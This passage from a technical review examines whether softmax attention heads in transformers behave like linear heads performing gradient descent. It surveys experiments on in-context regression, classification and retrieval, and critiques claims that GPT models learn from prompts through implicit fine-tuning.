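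The replacement raised the loss noticeably when the states had few dimensions. As the dimension grew, this increase shrank, and from the second layer onwards the linear layers performed almost as well as the originals. The first layer was the exception at every dimension. It attended to the current and preceding tokens, and a linear readout of its output could recover the preceding state almost perfectly. It was copying each state into the next position, which put an input and its label together for later layers to use, as in the (xⱼ, yⱼ) tokens of the original construction. Copying from one exact position requires the sharp weights that softmax provides.

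von Oswald and colleagues explain the role of dimension by comparing two ways to predict the next state. One is to look for the past state most similar to the current one and repeat what followed it, which calls for large scores and sharp weights. In high dimensions, even the most similar past state is usually far away, and the error of such methods grows rapidly. The other is to fit a linear rule by least squares, whose error hardly depends on the dimension as long as the sequence lengthens in proportion. High-dimensional linear data therefore reward the algorithm that linear heads can carry out. The same softmax architecture might well learn something less linear from data that reward retrieval, and [heads that copy earlier text](#) are a known case.

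Other evidence from the same models points towards gradient-based fitting. A linear readout could predict the next state more accurately with each further layer. A softmax model with seven attention layers also reduced its error over the sequence in almost the same way as seven steps of an optimisation algorithm that linear layers can implement, even though von Oswald and colleagues had tuned that algorithm for its own performance and not to match the model. For models built purely from linear attention, they also compared weights, and an expression with 16 parameters per head reproduced a trained six-layer model that had 3,200 per head. They report no comparably close match for the weights of the softmax models, so the case for a shared mechanism is weaker there.

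The distillation test measured only loss, on synthetic sequences, and replaced one layer at a time. Each linear layer sat between softmax layers, and those after it may have compensated for its errors. Replacing all the layers after the first together could do more damage than the separate results suggest, and replacing the first layer as well would remove the copying that the others depend on.

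## In-context classification and selection: where softmax heads compute something else

Regression labels are numbers, so a head can add up small contributions from many examples and scale the total. A language model chooses among a fixed list of tokens, which makes its task closer to classification. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained single-head models to classify points from labeled examples in the prompt. The linear head again took a plain gradient step. The softmax head weighted nearby examples far more than distant ones and predicted clearly better.

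### One gradient step on a classification loss

For each prompt, Dragutinović and colleagues drew five class vectors at random from the unit sphere in d dimensions. Each point on the sphere belongs to the class with the nearest vector. The prompt contains 100 labeled points, 20 from each class, but not the class vectors. Each token joins a point xⱼ to its one-hot label yⱼ, a list of five numbers with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The query x has zeros in place of a label, and the head outputs a logit for each class in those positions. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The linear model also has this final softmax but omits the softmax over attention weights.

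Logistic regression with C classes predicts softmax(Wx) and fits W by gradient descent on the cross-entropy, which is minus the log of the probability given to the right label. The gradient for one example is (p − y)xᵀ, where p holds the predicted probabilities. If W starts at zero, every entry of p is 1/C, and one step of size η gives the logits

(η/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − 1/C)(xⱼ·x)

The 1/C term adds the same amount to every class, and the final softmax ignores such shifts. The rest is

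(η/n) Σⱼ yⱼ (xⱼ·x)

This is the linear head from the regression task, with one-hot labels. A second descent step would need the updated p at every example. The updated p is a nonlinear function of xⱼ, so further linear layers cannot simply continue the descent as they do in regression.

Because the classes have equal numbers of examples, each logit is proportional to the dot product of the query with the average of that class's points. The linear head therefore reduces 100 points to five averages, which can be too little information to classify a query correctly. Suppose the class vectors lie on a circle at 0°, 20°, −20°, 120° and −120°. The class at 0° fills the arc from −10° to 10°, and the class at 20° fills the arc from 10° to 70°. If the points spread evenly over each arc, the two averages point to 0° and 40° and have lengths 0.995 and 0.955. A query at 20° is equally far from both directions,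 so the class at 0° gets the larger logit because its average is longer. The head then picks the wrong class, even though the query coincides with the right class's vector.

A linear rule would classify every point correctly if the rows of its matrix W were the class vectors. The failure arises because a single gradient step from zero produces the averages instead.

### A Gaussian kernel with a varying step size

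The derivation still works if a feature map φ(x) replaces x. The dot products then become kernel values k(xⱼ, x). Dragutinović and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel

k(xⱼ, x) = exp(−‖xⱼ − x‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is the kernel width, the distance over which an example keeps a substantial weight. For vectors of length one, ‖xⱼ − x‖² equals 2 − 2xⱼ·x, so the kernel is exp(xⱼ·x/σ²) times a constant. A softmax head with scores xⱼ·x/σ² and an output multiplier c therefore computes the logits

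c Σⱼ yⱼ k(xⱼ, x) / Σⱼ k(xⱼ, x)

This is a gradient step in the kernel's feature space with step size

η = c / (average of k(xⱼ, x) over the prompt)

The step is small when many examples lie near the query and large when few do.

In the example on the circle, a kernel with σ = 0.1 (about 6°) gives the correct class 89% of the weight for the query at 20°. The average kernel value is 0.136 for a query at 0°, in the most crowded arc, and 0.026 for a query at 125°, in a sparse one, so the step size is about five times as large at 125° as at 0°.

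"Gradient step" describes this only loosely, because each query has its own step size, whereas an optimiser takes one step and applies the resulting function to every query. The same expression is also c times the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which is a weighted vote among neighbours. [Kernel accounts of trained heads](#) start from that interpretation.

The assumption of unit length also matters, because if lengths vary, the exponential of the score is the Gaussian kernel times a factor that grows with the length of xⱼ, so longer vectors get extra weight. Dragutinović and colleagues justify the assumption with layer normalisation, although in a real model the query and key matrices can change the lengths again.

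### What the trained heads do

To test whether training finds these solutions, Dragutinović and colleagues compared each trained head with the corresponding algorithm. They chose the algorithm's parameters by a grid search for low loss, without fitting them to the head. On 512 prompts, they compared the loss, the prediction's entropy and the probability of the right class. During training, they also tracked how far apart the two predictions were and how closely their derivatives with respect to the query agreed. Comparing derivatives makes the test stricter because two models can give the same answer but respond differently to a small change in the query. In five dimensions, both the linear and the softmax head came very close to their algorithms on all these measures.

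The trained weights also match the formula. In three dimensions, Dragutinović and colleagues read the kernel width and the multiplier c directly from the trained matrices, and the formula with these two values reproduced the head's predictions. Moderately different values fitted much worse. The width they found is equivalent to σ ≈ 0.3, so the scores of the nearest and farthest possible examples differ by 22. A softmax head is far from its linear limit at that gap. The evidence for a shared mechanism is good, but it covers only one layer without MLPs or layer normalisation.

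The match was less complete in other dimensions. In two dimensions, attention was so sharp that the derivatives were numerically unstable. In ten dimensions, the head and the algorithm differed slightly, and c was still growing after very long training. The best c in the grid search was near 8,000. With such a large multiplier, class logits stay moderate only if the attention weights are almost equal, which suggests that the best softmax head in ten dimensions is nearly linear. One head would be enough, without the opposed pair that regression needs, because the average label is the same for every class, so the final softmax cancels it.

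Some softmax heads learned a different procedure, which Dragutinović and colleagues call elimination. These heads attended to the examples farthest from the query and subtracted their labels. Elimination was the less common outcome across 20 random seeds, but it occurred more often when there were few classes. A negative score scale combined with a negative output weight produces this effect, as in the negative heads that He and colleagues found in regression. So softmax heads can learn different mechanisms even on the same task with the same architecture.

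### Separating kernel width from step size

A trained softmax head could beat a linear head because it learns a suitable kernel width, because its step size varies, or both. To separate these explanations, Dragutinović and colleagues compared four models in two dimensions: the linear head, the full softmax head, a softmax head with σ fixed at 1, and a kernel gradient step with the best width but one constant step size.

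Fixing σ at 1 removed most of the advantage. At that width, the closest possible example gets only about seven times the weight of one on the opposite side of the circle, so the head cannot concentrate on nearby examples. The kernel step with a constant step size was about as accurate as the full softmax head but had a higher loss, because the denominator Σⱼ k(xⱼ, x) is the same for every class. Dividing by it changes the confidence of a prediction but not which class scores highest.

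Another experiment placed queries in either the densest or the sparsest part of lopsided prompts. The best constant step size differed between the two cases, so any single value was a compromise. The softmax head's step varies, and it suited both. Queries in sparse regions were also easier to classify, since usually only one class is nearby.

The size of the benefit depends on the dimension. Dragutinović and colleagues found the biggest difference between constant and varying steps in two and three dimensions, where the best kernel is narrow and the number of close neighbours varies most. The benefit may be smaller for heads in language models, whose keys and queries have many more dimensions.

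### Windows that fit the function

Kernel width also matters when labels are continuous. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues) studied a softmax head that predicts f(x) as a weighted average of noisy labels from the prompt. The examples with substantial weight form its attention window. Widening the window averages out more noise but brings in examples where f has a different value. Equal weights are best if f is constant, while only the nearest example is useful if f changes very quickly.

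Collins and colleagues prove that training settles this trade-off according to the tasks it sees. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the functions, the fastest rate at which they can change, and define

Λ = nL² / (variance of the label noise)

For functions made of two linear pieces in d dimensions, the scale of the best scores lies between constant multiples of Λ^(1/(d+2)) and Λ^(2/(d+2)). In five dimensions, doubling L raises these bounds by factors of about 1.2 and 1.5, which narrows the window, while more noise widens it.

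A linear head cannot adjust in this way, because rescaling its scores leaves the ratios between its weights unchanged. Collins and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, even the best linear head has a higher loss than the trained softmax head.

The window adapts to the training tasks and then stays fixed. A head trained on functions with one value of L predicts well on new functions with a similar L, but it does worse on functions that change much faster or slower. The result also depends on Collins and colleagues' use of a single head with its output weight fixed at 1, which forces it to average labels. On purely linear functions, He and colleagues' pairs of heads with large opposite output weights learned an approximate gradient step instead. A softmax layer with several heads can use either method.

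### When one token holds the answer

In an extreme case of selection, only one token in the prompt matters. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) formalises this as single-location regression, a task motivated by retrieval in language models. Each token is a random vector, and the target y is the projection of one relevant token onto a hidden direction v. A model can find that token using a second hidden direction k. In one version of the task, the relevant token's projection onto k is shifted upwards. In another, a token's chance of being relevant grows exponentially with its projection onto k. The model has to learn both directions in training and then find the relevant token in each new prompt.

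The best predictor weights each token's projection onto v by the probability pℓ that token ℓ is the relevant one. In both versions, these probabilities are

pℓ = exp(c χℓ) / Σₘ exp(c χₘ)

where χℓ is token ℓ's projection onto k and the constant c depends on the signal strength. This is exactly a set of softmax weights, so a softmax head can be optimal. If y has variance 1 and no added noise, the lowest possible squared error, which Duranthon and colleagues call the Bayes risk, amounts to 1 − E[Σℓ pℓ²]. It is zero when the prompt always identifies the token with certainty.

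Linear attention cannot reach this risk. In the second version with a very strong signal, the relevant token is always the one with the highest χℓ, and the softmax head's risk tends to zero. For prompts of a fixed length L, one can work out the linear head's risk directly. Give token ℓ the weight a + bχℓ, and let μ be the expected maximum of L standard Gaussian numbers. The expected squared error is then

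1 − 2(a + bμ) + L(a² + b²)

and its minimum, at a = 1/L and b = μ/L, is 1 − (1 + μ²)/L.

| Tokens in the prompt | Equal weights | Best linear head | Softmax head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0 |

With 100 tokens, the linear head does little better than ignoring the scores, because small contributions from 99 irrelevant tokens swamp the relevant one.

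Linear heads do better in the first version if the signal is strong enough. When the relevant token's score is on average √ν standard deviations higher than the others, a similar calculation gives a linear head a risk of 1/(1 + 1/(L−1) + ν/L), which approaches zero once ν is much larger than L. A softmax head only needs ν to be well above 2 ln L. With 1,000 tokens and ν = 40, the linear head's risk is still 0.96, while the softmax head puts nearly all its weight on the right token in most prompts.

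Duranthon and colleagues also tested a head that applies a sigmoid-shaped function to each score separately and a kernelized head that divides by the sum but uses a softer function than the exponential. From these comparisons, they attribute softmax's advantage to both the exponential and the division. When they limited the training data, softmax was no longer optimal but still consistently beat linear attention.

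Softmax is exactly optimal partly because the task's design makes the odds between two tokens exponential in the difference of their scores. If the odds followed another function, a kernelized head with that function would be optimal instead. Exponential odds are still a natural choice, because they arise whenever a Gaussian variable has a shifted mean.

### One summary for all queries or one for each

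A linear head compresses the prompt into its matrix S before the query enters. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) uses heads whose keys and values are single numbers, so S is also a single number, which all queries share and can only rescale. A softmax head computes a new weighted average for each query, so different queries can retrieve different information.

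Raj and Reddy's theory predicts when linear heads with a fixed budget of such numbers achieve more by spreading it over many layers than by using it all in one. Depth does not help when the regression rules are drawn from a Gaussian distribution. It can help when the rules are arranged as the leaves of a binary tree, because each layer can infer one branch, which determines what the next layer should measure.

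Softmax heads can exceed the budget because their summaries can differ between queries. Nevertheless, when Raj and Reddy trained softmax models on the tree task, deep models again beat shallow ones once the budget passed roughly the predicted size. The prediction therefore carries over to the outputs of softmax models, but the mechanism is untested there, because Raj and Reddy replaced the keys in later layers with keys from another prompt only in linear models. The task may also hide the difference between the two kinds of head, since all queries in a prompt follow the same rule and one shared summary is enough.

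### Discrete labels with a linear rule

A linear stand-in can still work when labels are discrete. In *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026), each prompt has a hidden direction w, and an input x has label 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β w·x)), so the ideal logit β w·x is linear in the query. The paper derives the distribution of a linear head's logits when the prompt length grows in proportion to the dimension d and the number of training prompts grows as d². The head's logit is a rescaled version of the ideal one plus noise from the short prompt and from limited training. *In-context classification* also studies calibration, which is whether events predicted with 70% probability happen 70% of the time. More training prompts reduce the linear model's error but can move it from underconfidence to overconfidence or the reverse.

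They then trained a softmax attention block in 32 dimensions and compared its logits with the linear theory. In all four settings, the softmax logits varied noticeably less than both the linear theory's logits and the ideal ones. With longer prompts, the softmax logits varied more and came closer to the ideal. The softmax model had a lower loss than the linear theory with 5d² training prompts (about 5,000), but a higher loss with 20d² (about 20,000).

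Rysmakhanov and colleagues call this experiment preliminary and use the linear theory only as a reference. They trained the softmax model with weight decay and early stopping, which both tend to keep logits small, so the lower variance may not come from softmax itself. The reversal in loss still shows that neither model is always better on this task.

Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, show more precisely when the nonlinearity matters. They extend the infinite-prompt formula from a single Gaussian to several clusters with means mₖ, proportions πₖ and a shared covariance Γ. With a = KᵀQz as before, the softmax head outputs

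VΓa + V Σₖ αₖ mₖ, where αₖ is proportional to πₖ exp(mₖ·a)

The first term is the linear map from the Gaussian case. The second term selects clusters based on the query, while linear attention always combines them in the fixed proportions πₖ.

If the two clusters are two classes, the best classifier is linear, and a single softmax head can represent it. Gabet and colleagues prove that training has no bad local minima unless the class means are mirror images of each other. They prove convergence only for starting points near certain solutions and for one symmetric special case.

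Removing noise from a point in the same kind of data requires selection, because the best estimate depends on which cluster the point came from. Suppose two equally common clusters have means −1 and 1 and variance 0.1, and the noise has variance 0.4. For an observation of 0.5, the best estimate is 0.71, but the best linear map gives 0.37. Gabet and colleagues prove that linear attention has an error well above the optimum on such tasks however many heads it has, while two softmax heads can match the optimal estimate exactly.

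A linear head is therefore more likely to be a poor stand-in for a softmax head when a task relies on locality or a single relevant token than when it merely has discrete labels. Locality and single-token tasks both require weights that rise steeply for a few tokens, and which tokens those are depends on the query. A linear head can approximate such weights only when the kernel is very wide or the relevant token's signal is strong relative to prompt length.

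## The claim that GPT models learn from prompts by gradient descent

The small models in the last two sections were trained on the same kind of task that they were later given in prompts. GPT models, OpenAI's family of language models, are trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text, yet they can also learn from examples in a prompt. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) proposed that they too learn by gradient descent, on their own weights. A prompt with examples would then amount to implicit fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. The paper's derivation uses linear attention, but its evidence comes from softmax models.

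### From weight updates to attention and back

The argument starts from the link between gradient descent and linear heads that the regression construction used, but allows any loss. Take a linear layer that computes W₀x. Gradient descent gives each training input x′ⱼ an error signal eⱼ, which is minus the learning rate times the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. The weights change by Σⱼ eⱼx′ⱼᵀ, so for a new input x the trained layer computes

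(W₀ + Σⱼ eⱼx′ⱼᵀ) x = W₀x + Σⱼ eⱼ (x′ⱼ·x)

The last term is a raw linear head, with the training inputs as its keys, the error signals as its values and x as its query. This is the dual form of gradient descent. It is exact, and Dai and colleagues trace it to work by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964 and Irie and colleagues in 2022.

They then ran the argument in reverse. A typical prompt contains demonstrations, which are example inputs with their labels, followed by a new input to classify. A softmax head at the last position attends to both. At this point Dai and colleagues drop the softmax and the factor √D, "for ease of qualitative analysis", which leaves

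o ≈ Σ_new vⱼ(kⱼ·q) + Σ_demo vⱼ(kⱼ·q) = (W_ZSL + ΔW_ICL) q

The first sum runs over the tokens of the new input and the second over the demonstrations. W_ZSL is the sum of vⱼkⱼᵀ over the new input, and ΔW_ICL is the same sum over the demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the head would use W_ZSL alone (ZSL stands for zero-shot learning). Dai and colleagues read W_ZSL as initial weights, ΔW_ICL as an update to them, and the demonstrations' value vectors as "meta-gradients". In the recurrent form of a linear head, the two matrices add up to the running matrix S.

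A softmax head does not split this way, because all its weights share one denominator. If λ is the share of the attention weight that falls on the demonstrations, the output is

o = (1 − λ) o_new + λ o_demo

where o_new and o_demo are what the head would output from each part of the prompt alone. Suppose the new input has one token and the demonstrations have two, all with equal scores. A linear head keeps the first token's contribution and adds two more to it. In a softmax head, the first token's weight falls from 1 to 1/3. Since λ also depends on the query, no fixed matrix ΔW gives the right output for every query.

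The argument has another gap, unrelated to softmax. In the forward direction, eⱼ comes from a loss, so it depends on the label and the layer's current prediction, and with squared error it is zero when the prediction is right. In the reverse direction, the value vector W_V xⱼ replaces eⱼ. It depends only on the vector at that position, so the formula never compares a prediction with a label. The von Oswald construction for regression fills this gap by choosing matrices that make the values equal to errors. Dai and colleagues assume nothing about the weights, so their identity holds even for a head with random matrices, which learns nothing useful from its prompt. The identity also does not specify which loss the head is supposed to reduce.

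From the second layer onwards, the vectors of the new input already carry information that earlier heads took from the demonstrations. So even if every head is linear, W_ZSL is not the matrix that the model would have used without the demonstrations.

### Evidence from two GPT models

Dai and colleagues experimented on two pretrained GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and left the softmax in place. They compared prompting with fine-tuning on six text classification datasets, four for sentiment or subjectivity, one for news topics and one for logical inference. They gave each model up to 32 demonstrations, either in its prompt or as training data.

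"Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?" compares prompting with a form of fine-tuning designed to resemble it. The fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and took one step on each demonstration, in the same order and with the same wording as in the prompt. The paper then lists the shared training data, order and focus on keys and values among the properties that the two methods have in common. Those similarities result from the design, so they cannot count as evidence for the theory.

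The four measurements comparing prompting with fine-tuning are more informative. The first was the share of the examples corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also corrected. The second was the cosine similarity between the changes the two methods made to each attention layer's output, which is 1 when the changes have the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The third compared the two methods' attention scores within the new input. The fourth was the rank correlation between the prompted model's attention to demonstration tokens and a corresponding quantity for the fine-tuned model, computed from the dual form.

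| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning's corrections that prompting shares | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Cosine of changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Cosine of attention scores | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to demonstrations | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random weights |

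Prompting was accurate in general, which may partly explain the high overlap in the first row. On the movie-review dataset SST2, the smaller model, when prompted, correctly answered 92.7% of all examples and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected, so the overlap there is no more than its overall accuracy would produce. On most of the other datasets the overlap was higher than the accuracy, but some of that excess probably comes from easy examples, which any sensible method would correct.

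In the other rows, the similarity is well above chance but far from identity. A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees. Comparing against random changes is also a weak test. Both methods use the same demonstrations and both improve the answers, so two unrelated learning procedures might well pass it.

The accuracy results count against a close equivalence between prompting and fine-tuning, because prompting helped much more. Averaged over the six datasets, the smaller model scored about 55% without demonstrations, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with demonstrations in the prompt.

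Dai and colleagues also used the analogy to design a new attention layer. Gradient descent often works better with momentum, a running average of past gradients, so they added a running average of past value vectors to each head's output. In models with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six prompting tasks from 51.9% to 54.7% and slightly improved next-token prediction. But the added term favours recent tokens, and they cite earlier work in which a recency bias helped language models, so that bias could explain the improvement without gradient descent.

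The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that ordinary attention "may be more complex" than the relaxed linear form, but it states its claim more confidently in the abstract and conclusion.

### The same scores in untrained transformers

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated these measurements on the 1.3B model and found a fault in the second one. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each attention output to length one before computing the change. Suppose z is the output without demonstrations, and prompting and fine-tuning add unrelated random vectors r and r′, each √3 times as long as z. Both new outputs are then twice as long as z, and after rescaling the changes are

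(r − z) / 2‖z‖ and (r′ − z) / 2‖z‖

Both changes contain −z, which gives them a cosine of 1/4. Two unrelated changes can thus score higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. If the random vectors were only as long as z, the cosine would still be about 0.15. When Deutch and colleagues skipped the rescaling, the average score in the real model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

They also changed how they compared attention scores. They originally compared the scores themselves, which are similar largely because both start from the same model. They now compare only how each set of scores differs from the scores without demonstrations.

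Their most telling control was an untrained transformer. Such a model can't learn from its prompt, so any similarity it shows between prompting and fine-tuning must have another source. They tested one model with entirely random weights and another with random weights everywhere except the embeddings and layer normalisation, which were kept from the trained model.

| Cosine between prompting and fine-tuning | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
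| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output changes, trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Output changes, trained embeddings only | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Output changes, untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention changes, trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention changes, trained embeddings only | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Attention changes, untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

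For output changes, the untrained models score as well as the trained one on every dataset except CB. This would be expected if the score reflects the architecture, since the dual form also holds for random weights. This result removes most of the support this measure gave the theory.

Deutch and colleagues' second measure, which compares attention changes, doesn't support their more general conclusion that untrained models match or exceed trained ones. On this measure, the trained model averages 0.22 over the five datasets, against 0.15 for the untrained model and 0.10 for the one with trained embeddings. The comparison also leaves out the news dataset AGNews, where the trained model had its highest scores on both measures (0.18 and 0.50). So training seems to increase the resemblance in attention, though the resemblance stays weak.

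Deutch and colleagues also point out a mismatch in how information flows. When a model reads a prompt, a layer's output can depend only on the layers before it, a constraint they call layer causality. In ordinary fine-tuning, a layer's update depends on a gradient that comes back from the end of the network through all the later layers. That gradient isn't available during a single forward pass.

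They therefore tried a variant of gradient descent that satisfies it. The variant takes the vector after each attention layer, converts it directly into a next-token prediction using the model's final layer normalisation and output matrix, and computes the error of this early prediction. It then updates only that layer, one token at a time. The table gives the average cosines over all six datasets.

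| Measure | Ordinary gradient descent | Layer-causal version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output changes, with rescaling | 0.187 | 0.279 |
| Output changes, without rescaling | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| Attention scores | 0.435 | 0.283 |
| Changes in attention scores | 0.267 | 0.336 |

The layer-causal version is closer to prompting on both corrected measures, except on AGNews. It takes much larger steps than ordinary gradient descent, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that step size explains the gain. They also compared the layer-causal scores with scores from ordinary gradient descent in untrained models. The analogous control would have been to run the layer-causal version on an untrained model, and without it the improvement is open to the objection they raised against Dai and colleagues.

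### Fine-tuning LLaMA on its own demonstrations

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, examined the predictions of LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on four classification datasets. They began with the order of the demonstrations. If prompting were equivalent to some learning algorithm, reordering the demonstrations would change the results of both in the same way. Standard gradient descent averages the gradient over all examples, so their order has no effect, but prompted models are well known to be sensitive to it.

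Deutch and colleagues reply that order also matters in gradient descent if one applies it to the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. Shen and colleagues had measured this case. Across ten orderings of eight AGNews demonstrations, LLaMA's output probabilities varied much more under prompting than under stochastic gradient descent or Adam, both of which depend on order.

This difference arises because a language model encodes positions and because causal masking lets later demonstrations use earlier ones but not the reverse. Softmax does not cause it, since a single head without position information gives the same output when the tokens it attends to are reordered, whether it is a softmax head or a linear one, because both compute sums.

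Shen and colleagues then compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting with the ten most probable after fine-tuning. These lists consistently overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. The same was true when they fine-tuned only the value matrix of one middle or one deep layer, where they guessed a smaller model that learns from the prompt might be.

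The fine-tuning in this comparison was very different from the single small step in the theory, though. Shen and colleagues ran 200 passes over at most eight demonstrations, and the model probably overfitted, as they suggest. With 512 demonstrations instead of eight, accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 0.42 to 0.69 on AGNews and from 0.49 to 0.75 on SST2. Different fine-tuned versions of the model also overlapped little with each other. The experiment is good evidence that a prompt doesn't act like thorough fine-tuning on a few examples, but weaker evidence that it doesn't act like a small update.

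They interpret the gap as a sign that a prompted model recognises the task from the demonstrations and applies what it learned in training. This would explain why eight examples can be enough for a prompt but far too few for fine-tuning. On this reading, the prompted model also differs from the regression models, whose prompts had to supply the rule itself.

*IA2* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning methods, tests newer models from the Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 families, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. For each model, it compares the internal activations of a copy given demonstrations in its prompt with those of a copy trained on the same demonstrations until convergence. The activations at the output positions had low similarity, which suggests that the mismatch isn't peculiar to older models. The paper also reports that training a model to reproduce the prompted activations improves ordinary fine-tuning.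 This would help little if fine-tuning already produced those activations. Because the comparison uses training to convergence, it has the same limitation as the LLaMA experiment.

### Hand-built weights and real ones

Shen and colleagues also criticised the theoretical work on regression, in which researchers train and test models on prompts from the same task. They distinguished two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that training on ordinary text produces such weights. Constructions and toy models support the first, but many readers took them as evidence for the second.

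The weights that von Oswald and colleagues built by hand are very different from LLaMA's. If their construction were scaled up to LLaMA's vectors of 4,096 numbers for each input and each label, the query and key matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros and the value matrix about 75% zeros. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero.

This comparison is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks. Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream, and the matrices with them, would fill the constructed matrices with nonzero entries without changing the computation. A count of zeros therefore cannot distinguish a rotated version of the construction from a different algorithm. Comparing the matrices' rank, or their effect on known inputs, would be a better test.

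They also object that the output matrix contains the factor η/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. A trained model's weights are fixed before N is known, and the factor is infinite when there are no demonstrations. This problem is at least partly due to the missing softmax, since the softmax models of He and colleagues worked on longer prompts and their linear model did not.

Finally, Shen and colleagues followed GPT-J, another open language model, through part of its training. Its ability to classify news from examples in the prompt stayed about the same while its weights kept changing. They conclude that in-context learning does not depend on one particular setting of the weights, so a proof about one setting would not explain it.

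### Putting the softmax back

Defenders of the analogy have tried to remove its dependence on linear attention. Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, use the feature map φ of the exponential kernel, leaving out the √D. They then define a separate dual model f(x) = Wφ(x) and train it for one step on the loss

L = −(1/ηD) Σⱼ vⱼ·Wφ(kⱼ)

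where η is the learning rate and D is now the softmax denominator instead of the vector length. The step adds (1/D) Σⱼ vⱼφ(kⱼ)ᵀ to W. With suitable starting weights, the trained model's output for the query q is exactly the output of the softmax head. The argument needs no special weights or token format, and unlike the original one it specifies a loss.

In the proof, however, D is the sum of φ(kⱼ)·φ(q) over the whole prompt, so it is constant only for a fixed query. The starting weights also contain 1/D, so each query gets its own initial model and its own loss, much as the step size varied between queries in Dragutinović and colleagues' classification experiments.

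The loss is also unusual. It is linear in W, so its gradient does not depend on how well the model performs, and a second step would repeat the first. Ren and Liu note that W could grow without limit. The targets are the head's own value vectors, and the correct labels have no special role. Ren and Liu call this self-supervised learning and stress that it happens in the dual model, not the original transformer. Their claim is therefore weaker than Dai and colleagues' claim, and the failed comparisons with fine-tuning do not contradict it.

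Their numerical check used a small attention layer trained on regression tasks, with 1,200 random features standing in for the exponential. The dual model reproduced the layer's output, as the algebra requires. Results were mixed on the more demanding test of whether the dual view can be used to predict how to improve attention. A penalty that should have kept W small made their regression model worse, while reversing its sign sped up training. On four language datasets, the best of several modified versions of BERT, an older language model, outperformed the original, but most settings gave small or inconsistent gains.

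Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, bypass the kernel altogether by moving the update from the attention layer to the MLP after it. Let a be the attention output without the demonstrations, a′ the output with them, and W the first matrix of the MLP. Define

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Then (W + ΔW)a = Wa′, so the altered MLP gives the same output for the shorter prompt as the original gives for the full one. The proof holds for softmax attention because it uses only the vectors a and a′, however they were computed. Later work extends the result to more realistic architectures. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a version for a block like those in Google's Gemma models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) covers every position in the sequence and finds that each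 needs a different update.

Dherin and colleagues show that the series of updates produced by adding the tokens one by one can be written as gradient descent. They acknowledge that any series of updates can be written this way, given a suitable linear loss, and that the identity holds for any prompt and for untrained weights. To recover a recognisable objective, least squares, they return to linear attention and hand-chosen weights. For softmax, they offer experiments on in-context linear regression in which the implicit updates behave similarly to fine-tuning. Those experiments may tell us something about regression models, but the exact identity cannot explain why trained language models learn from prompts and untrained ones do not.

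### How much of the failure is due to softmax

Removing the softmax led Dai and colleagues to a false picture of a single head, in which demonstrations add a fixed update and leave everything else unchanged. Ren and Liu corrected the algebra, but their version has constants that change with the query. Most of the other problems with the claim would remain even if the heads were linear. Value vectors would still not be errors, later layers still couldn't send gradients back during a forward pass, and rescaling the outputs would still make the cosine similarity between unrelated changes positive. The difference between training on text prediction and training on regression prompts also doesn't depend on the form of attention.

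All the pretrained models in these comparisons had softmax heads, so it is unknown how much of the measured mismatch comes from softmax. Repeating the measurements in a language model with linear heads, along with an untrained control, would help answer this. If prompting and fine-tuning differed just as much in the linear-head model, softmax could not be the main reason for the mismatch.

The negative results also apply mainly to gradient descent on the transformer's own weights. Deutch and colleagues distinguish this from the shallow gradient descent studied in the regression literature, where a transformer fits a small linear or kernel model inside its activations. The gradient of such a model is simple enough that a forward pass could plausibly compute it. Shen and colleagues tested two possible locations for such a model in LLaMA but could not search the rest, so they leave the equivalence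 between in-context learning and gradient descent as an open hypothesis.

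## Kernel descriptions of trained attention heads

Ren and Liu could restore the softmax to the gradient-descent argument because the exponential of a dot product is a kernel. Statisticians have studied kernels for decades, so describing attention as a kernel method would make many existing theorems applicable to it. Part of this description is exact for every softmax head, whatever its weights. Other parts are approximations, and one prominent claim holds only if training produces very particular weights.

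### Attention as a weighted average

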